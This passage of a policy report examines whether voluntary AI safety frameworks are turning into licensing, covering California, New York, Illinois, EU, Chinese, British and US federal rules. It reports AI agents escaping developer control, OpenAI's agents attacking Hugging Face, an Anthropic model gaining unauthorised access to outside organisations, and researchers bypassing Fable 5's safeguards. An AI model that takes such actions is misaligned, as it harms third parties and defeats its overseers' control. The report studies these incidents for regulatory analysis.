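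The legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, mainly because it focused on the size of a model rather than the risk of how people use it, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. The bill would have covered a large model doing harmless work but not a small one in a dangerous setting.

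Newsom objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover, not to the bill as a form of licensing. Meeting his objection could have meant regulating more developers, because many companies use small models in risky settings. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had warned its opponents that if AI caused a catastrophe before any such law existed, they would like the next bill much less. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

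## Do the state laws that passed go beyond transparency?

Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047: California in September 2025, New York that December, and Illinois in July 2026. All three go beyond transparency, mainly because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. That puts them at level 2 on the scale from promise to permission. None sets a standard for how safe a model must be, and none lets officials refuse or stop a release.

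### How California settled on transparency

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that AI companies needed safety protocols but objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of the technology. The expert group he convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called Wiener's next bill, SB 53, "light-touch" and said it was meant to carry out the group's recommendations.

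The working group's approach was "trust but verify". AI companies have most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for the government to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait. The law is supposed to produce the evidence they need to decide what to do next.

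The bill became less strict before it passed. The July 2025 version, with the changes a committee proposed, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. The final act doesn't require audits, and a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

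The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is also the best evidence so far that legislators copied the voluntary frameworks. Its findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them disclosed enough. New York's legislature repeated this passage almost word for word. So the critics are right that a voluntary practice became a legal duty. But the legislatures let the companies decide what goes in the frameworks. For example, a developer must have capability thresholds but chooses its own.

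### What the three laws require

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risks, but the main fines don't apply to it. This counts against the claim that such laws protect established firms, at least while their rivals are small.

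A large developer's framework must describe its thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and use of outside evaluators, among other things. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally.

The legislatures did decide which dangers a framework must address. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Both thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

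| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
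| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
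| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

Some summaries of New York's law describe the version before the amendments. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) mentions a minimum computing cost of $100 million and a threshold of 100 casualties. Neither is in the amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

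### Clauses that go beyond disclosure

The most important of these clauses requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In all three states, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't comply.

The weakness of this duty is that the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss one of its own deadlines could therefore lengthen the deadline first. Anthropic lengthened one in 2024, after missing a deadline. Prosecutors can punish a company for ignoring its framework but not for having a weak one, so a framework can also include a clause like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards in response to a careless rival.

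Whistleblower protections restrict what a company may do to its staff. California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protections cover only the small group of employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. In California, such an employee can sue over retaliation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

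Only Illinois requires an outside audit. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide unredacted documents and cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the change a move "from transparency to verification".

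The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster. The developer also doesn't need a favourable report before it releases a model, as it would have under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047. The audit mostly makes the level 2 duty easier to enforce, because the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report, which lists the developer's material deviations.

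New York and Illinois also have a clause that looks like a licence. In New York, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

This is registration, at level 1. Neither law lets officials reject a developer because its model is dangerous, and neither makes a developer wait for an answer after filing and paying. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. That would hardly keep a company with more than $500 million in revenue out of the state. Still, a future legislature could turn the rule into a licensing requirement by adding a few words about approval.

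New York's new office also has the broadest power to make rules. It can adopt any regulations it needs to carry out the law and can consider requiring more reports, such as information about what happened after an incident. The rule-making power of California's Office of Emergency Services is mainly limited to recognising equivalent federal reporting rules. The New York office could make disclosure considerably more burdensome, but the law doesn't authorise it to set safety standards or approve models.

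### The ban that New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a level 3 rule, much like the one in SB 1047.

Amendments later removed the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The new findings mention that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but this statement of purpose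 creates no duty of care.

New York offers evidence for both sides. Critics can point out that its legislature voted for a rule well beyond transparency less than a year after Newsom's veto. But California's milder law gave Hochul a substitute for that rule. In this case the framework law weakened a stricter bill, whereas the slippery-slope argument predicts that it would make stricter rules easier to pass.

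### What a broken framework would cost

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue spends just over $100 million on the computing power for a model, uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and releases the model in breach of its own framework. The three state laws would all cover this developer. SB 1047 would also have covered the model, because it applied only above $100 million.

| Law | Maximum fine for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | Conditions |
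|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | The violation happens in 2026 or later |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | The violation happens in 2027 or later, and the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | The violation happens in 2028 or later, when the framework duty begins |
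| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | About $10 million | About $30 million | The violation causes injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety |

A fine of $1 million is 1 percent of what this company spent on computing power and 0.05 percent of its revenue. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was ten times as high. The gap grows with the size of the model, because SB 1047's fines rose with the cost of training, while the newer fines are fixed. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

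The newer laws are stricter in one respect, though. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million when a company breaks a promise in its framework, even if the breach neither harmed nor threatened anyone. SB 1047 would have allowed no fine in that case. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to show that the company didn't follow its framework. All three states tie the fine to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a harmless breach would probably be much lower than the maximum.

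The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which the laws do not specify. If the company had broken ten separate commitments, California's fines could reach $10 million. New York's could reach the same amount with four violations, if the court treated the last three as "subsequent".

SB 1047 would have allowed a court to stop a release as well as impose fines. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts provide only for fines. A rich developer in a hurry might therefore decide that paying a $1 million fine is cheaper than delaying a model, although it would also have to consider its reputation and other lawsuits.

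### Have the laws become stricter?

Each state's law is somewhat tougher than the one before it. New York cut the deadline for reporting incidents from California's 15 days to 72 hours, tripled the maximum fine for repeated violations and created a new office. Illinois added the audit, two years earlier than California's committee had proposed for that state's bill. This fits the critics' prediction that framework duties would tighten step by step.

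The steps have been small, however, and have all stayed within levels 1 and 2. Taken alone, the final laws show steady tightening, but legislators mostly weakened the bills before they became final. California dropped audits, and New York dropped its ban.

Starting in 2028, New York's office must report every year on changes it thinks the legislature should make to its law, and Illinois's agency must do the same starting in 2029. These reports give the agencies a modest chance to lobby for their own growth, as Volokh would predict. But the agencies can also recommend looser rules, and California and Illinois bar cities from adding their own frontier AI rules.

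Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to get better information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also expect many governments to want proof of safety testing "before they allow models to be deployed", which sounds like a licence. They are predicting this rather than recommending it to California, but it suggests that people who support transparency laws expect them to be useful if governments ever require permission.

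Some of these experts have since moved into jobs where the laws matter. Singer and colleagues list one co-writer now at California's Office of Emergency Services and another now at Anthropic. Such moves are common in a small field, but a critic would also expect regulatory capture to begin this way.

### California's suit against OpenAI

It is hard to tell how well SB 53 is working. California keeps incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The other two states' laws have not taken effect.

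The most prominent case against a frontier developer began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Both laws apply to many kinds of business. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones.

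Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that its tests were secure. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

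Bonta can seek remedies under the older laws that SB 53 lacks. He is asking for an injunction and for abatement (an order to remove a nuisance), either of which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Under SB 53 he could ask for at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack does not seem to have hurt anyone. The July 2025 draft also counted a loss of control that damaged property. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

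Bonta has also had trouble getting information through subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his accusation that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Fifteen states had already joined to demand answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If the accusation is true, California had a transparency law but still didn't get much of the information it wanted about the year's best-known AI accident.

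Four days before Bonta's suit, several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, since only the attorney general can.

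If either suit succeeded, a judge might restrict AI development far more than any of the three framework laws does. That would be closer to a power to block development than to a licence, and it would rest on laws much older than the frameworks. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards, so the companies' public promises may still matter as evidence, which gives developers another reason to promise less.

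### The federal challenge

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on whether judges accept the government's arguments or Congress passes a law that overrides the states' laws.

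The administration also sought help from other agencies. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws, and California Attorney General Bonta opposed the inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. He had recently joined a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general who asked Congress not to block such laws.

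States still enacted new laws after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Illinois passed its law the following May by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed it that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

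The threat of a lawsuit may have influenced how states write their laws. New York limited the RAISE Act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, a limit that MultiState thinks may help the law survive a legal challenge. A narrow disclosure law is probably also easier to defend than a licensing requirement, because it interferes less with what a company can sell in other states.

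All three laws allow for a federal standard. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, California and New York can let developers follow those rules instead of the state's. Illinois has a similar provision but accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

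## Do laws outside the United States require permission to release a model?

China requires something close to permission for chatbots and similar services that are open to the public. The European Union does not, but it can act to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. Britain has no law on frontier models, though in October 2026 its government proposed powers to inspect and test them. China's rule, the closest of the three to a licence, did not develop from Western companies' safety frameworks.

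### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from unusually powerful capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below the threshold, which would let it include small but capable models like o1-mini.

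The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen well before training ends. The developer can proceed without a reply, so this is registration, level 1 on the scale from promise to permission.

The other duties reach level 3. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find faults, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are general, and the Commission and the EU's courts ultimately decide what satisfies them.

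The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office, which handles these models, can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's law firm summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

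A developer that refuses such a request can be fined. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to hand over information is enough to incur a fine, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with $2 billion in revenue could owe up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

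The power to restrict or recall a model is a blocking power, at level 4, and not a requirement for approval.

The Act does require something like approval for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must complete a conformity assessment before selling these systems. In most cases the developer does the assessment itself, but some systems need an outside body to sign off. The Commission proposed these rules in 2021, borrowing from EU law on the safety of products like toys and machinery. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

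### How company frameworks became a way to comply

The Act's duties are general, so it provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and advocacy groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

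The code's chapter on safety and security closely resembles a company framework. A signatory writes a "Safety and Security Framework" that divides each major risk into tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and says which safeguards each tier needs. It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with developing or releasing a model only if the risk falls within that limit. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider:

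- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for the last of these.

Unlike company frameworks, the code also gives officials a role. Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. Signatories must usually also bring in independent evaluators. A company can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but the AI Office can decide that the new version no longer meets the Act, whereas California's attorney general has no such power over a weak framework.

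This is strong evidence that company frameworks can supply a template for regulation. The code includes capability thresholds, evaluations and the promise to hold back, all in more detail than any American state law. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who oversaw the drafting, was also a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper which expressed the hope that companies' safety practices would grow into legal requirements.

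It is weaker evidence that the frameworks led to the law itself. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that required developers of "foundation models", an earlier term for much the same thing, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic published the first company framework three months later. The frameworks therefore influenced how developers comply with the Act more than whether they have to.

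Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Microsoft signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, which covers copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

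Meta had already published a safety framework by then. A company may willingly write such a document and still object to a regulator grading it, which counts against the theory that developers publish frameworks because they want strict law. The other developers' signatures don't prove that they wanted strict law either. They already had to obey the Act, and the code was probably the easiest way to show that they did.

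### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office has started cautiously. In its published answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says it prefers to check compliance through "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions between its staff and a developer. It keeps its formal powers for cases where the discussions are not enough.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how their models are used.

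According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the requests concern two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. These details of the Euronews report come from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

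It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that most of its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Commission could reply that developers must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If that argument fails, the Commission's strongest powers would apply only after a model reaches customers, and the EU would have little control over dangerous testing inside a company.

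All the known uses of the new powers are therefore requests for information. The EU could still have de facto licensing if developers held their models back until the AI Office seemed satisfied. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research which found that developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. But the figure for Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, was 7 percent. Much of the delay in the EU probably has causes other than the Act, such as privacy law.

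### China's filing system

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

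The word "filing" does not suggest a licence, since Chinese law has a separate term for administrative licences. The older rules on algorithms, which the Interim Measures refer to, give a company ten working days after launch to file, so under that text a company could release its model before filing.

The CAC has run the system much more strictly. A company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the service before passing the application to the national office. The company waits to launch until the service clears the review. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when the first group of services got clearance. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services. Apps that only connect to a model already on the list go through a lighter local registration.

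A 2024 technical standard shows what the reviewers look for. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 of the model's answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. Without the 5 percent limit, a model could pass by refusing everything.

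The Chinese standard is mostly about content. It covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but its first category is material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A model could fail the test for discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Biological weapons and models that escape human control, the main subjects of Western frameworks, play little part in the standard. A model above OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks could still pass.

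This works as prior approval, whatever the rules call it. A developer cannot safely launch a public service if the CAC never answers, which puts the system at level 5. A company needs approval only to release a model to the Chinese public, not to train one, use one internally or offer a service solely abroad.

The system grew out of China's controls on the internet. A 2018 regulation required security assessments for online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2022. The government published the Interim Measures in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy. Voluntary commitments came after these rules, the reverse of the order American critics warn about. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had organised.

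### The British clause

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation for longer than most countries. It hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and its AI Security Institute tests new models before release because developers agree to provide them. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government did not then introduce a frontier AI bill.

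By October 2026 ministers no longer thought cooperation was enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models. He said the government had been working with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models, which suggests that this access was not guaranteed. He also said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against loss of control and AI-driven cyberattacks, for instance by having companies report near misses.

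That bill was written to protect essential services such as energy, water and health care, not to regulate AI developers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that it passed the House of Commons in June 2026 and had finished two days of committee debate in the Lords by early September. The government tabled the AI amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

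Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model. She objects that the government introduced such a large change at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving October 26 as probably the only real chance to debate it.

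Both descriptions could be accurate, since a clause can grant broad powers that ministers intend to use narrowly. Much would depend on the secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, developers would not need approval before releasing a model. A duty to run government-prescribed tests is a level 3 rule, and it might not apply to developers outside the critical sectors. As of late October, the clause was still a proposed amendment.

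Separate amendments from August go further in one respect. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, they would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular supplier on national security grounds, possibly without naming the supplier in public. The amendments are based on the law that Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. If ministers applied the power to an AI developer, it would be a level 4 rule for those companies, though everyone else could keep using the developer's model.

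### Does licensing need a voluntary stage?

| Regime | Level | May a developer release a model if the government never answers? | Connection with company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3, with a blocking power at 4 | Yes | Legislators proposed duties for these models before the first framework; the code of practice later used frameworks as a way to comply |
| China's filing system | 5 in practice, for public services | No | None |
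| Britain's October clause (proposed) | 3 | Yes | Followed three years of voluntary testing and company promises |

China required approval for AI services without going through a voluntary stage first. Its regulator was used to reviewing online services in advance and had the staff and legal tools to do it, so it didn't need a template from companies. But China is a poor guide to what a democracy would do, because its government already controlled what the public could read online, and a developer that disliked the decision had little hope of overturning it in court.

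Britain fits the critics' theory badly. If voluntary frameworks led naturally to licensing, Britain should be further along than most countries. It co-hosted the Seoul summit where sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and its institute has more than 100 technical specialists who could staff a licensing agency. After three years, the government has proposed a testing power in a cyber security law, and Narayan justified the change by citing the new risks from AI agents. A critic could still say that three years is too short, or that Britain hesitates because it depends on American models and cannot risk losing them.

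The EU is the critics' best foreign example. Developers there already send officials a framework and a report on each model, and the AI Office has staff who can evaluate both. The EU could turn this into licensing just by making developers wait for the office to approve the report. The amendment would be short, but legislators would have to support it, and in 2026 they used their main revision of the AI Act to postpone the requirements that most resemble approval.

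## Did the Trump administration's voluntary reviews become licensing in practice?

The reviews came close to licensing for about four weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI could not offer their newest models without restrictions until the Trump administration was satisfied with the safeguards, although no law required them to get approval before a release. It is much less clear that this has continued, because the administration has not published its rules and no later refusal is publicly known.

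### The June executive order

The administration had opposed heavy regulation of AI but began to reconsider after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. By early May the White House was weighing a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block their release.

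Officials argued about the plan for weeks. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". David Sacks, the former AI czar who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, said the country needed to "harden our systems" against attack (both quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a stronger order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

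On June 2, Trump signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are not part of the definition.

The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will use the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could wait longer, since the order sets no time limit on the partner stage.

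The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes this to have ruled out an FDA for AI, though it adds that the benchmark lays the groundwork for a mandatory system. But the clause only stops officials from using this order as their authority for a licence. It doesn't forbid them to use some other authority, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

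### The shutdown of Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, the publicly available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

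The administration acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the model were also involved, and that the workaround exposed the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do what the researchers had demonstrated. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

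The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence to export something. For foreign users, this was an actual licensing requirement. But a developer that has received no such letter can release its model without asking permission. The power to send these letters is at level 4 on the scale from promise to permission, and a model named in one moves to level 5 for the users the letter covers.

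The department may not have had the authority to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a Fable user sends questions and gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department wrote that "potential access" to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

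The government could reply that foreign companies copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. That is a real concern, but under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the Fable order on these grounds.

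The controls ended through private negotiation. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to the broadcaster DW.

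### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

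OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the limits because it thought they were the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

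CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 after saying it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman had planned the public launch for June 26, 13 days earlier. He said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

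### Who gets a model first

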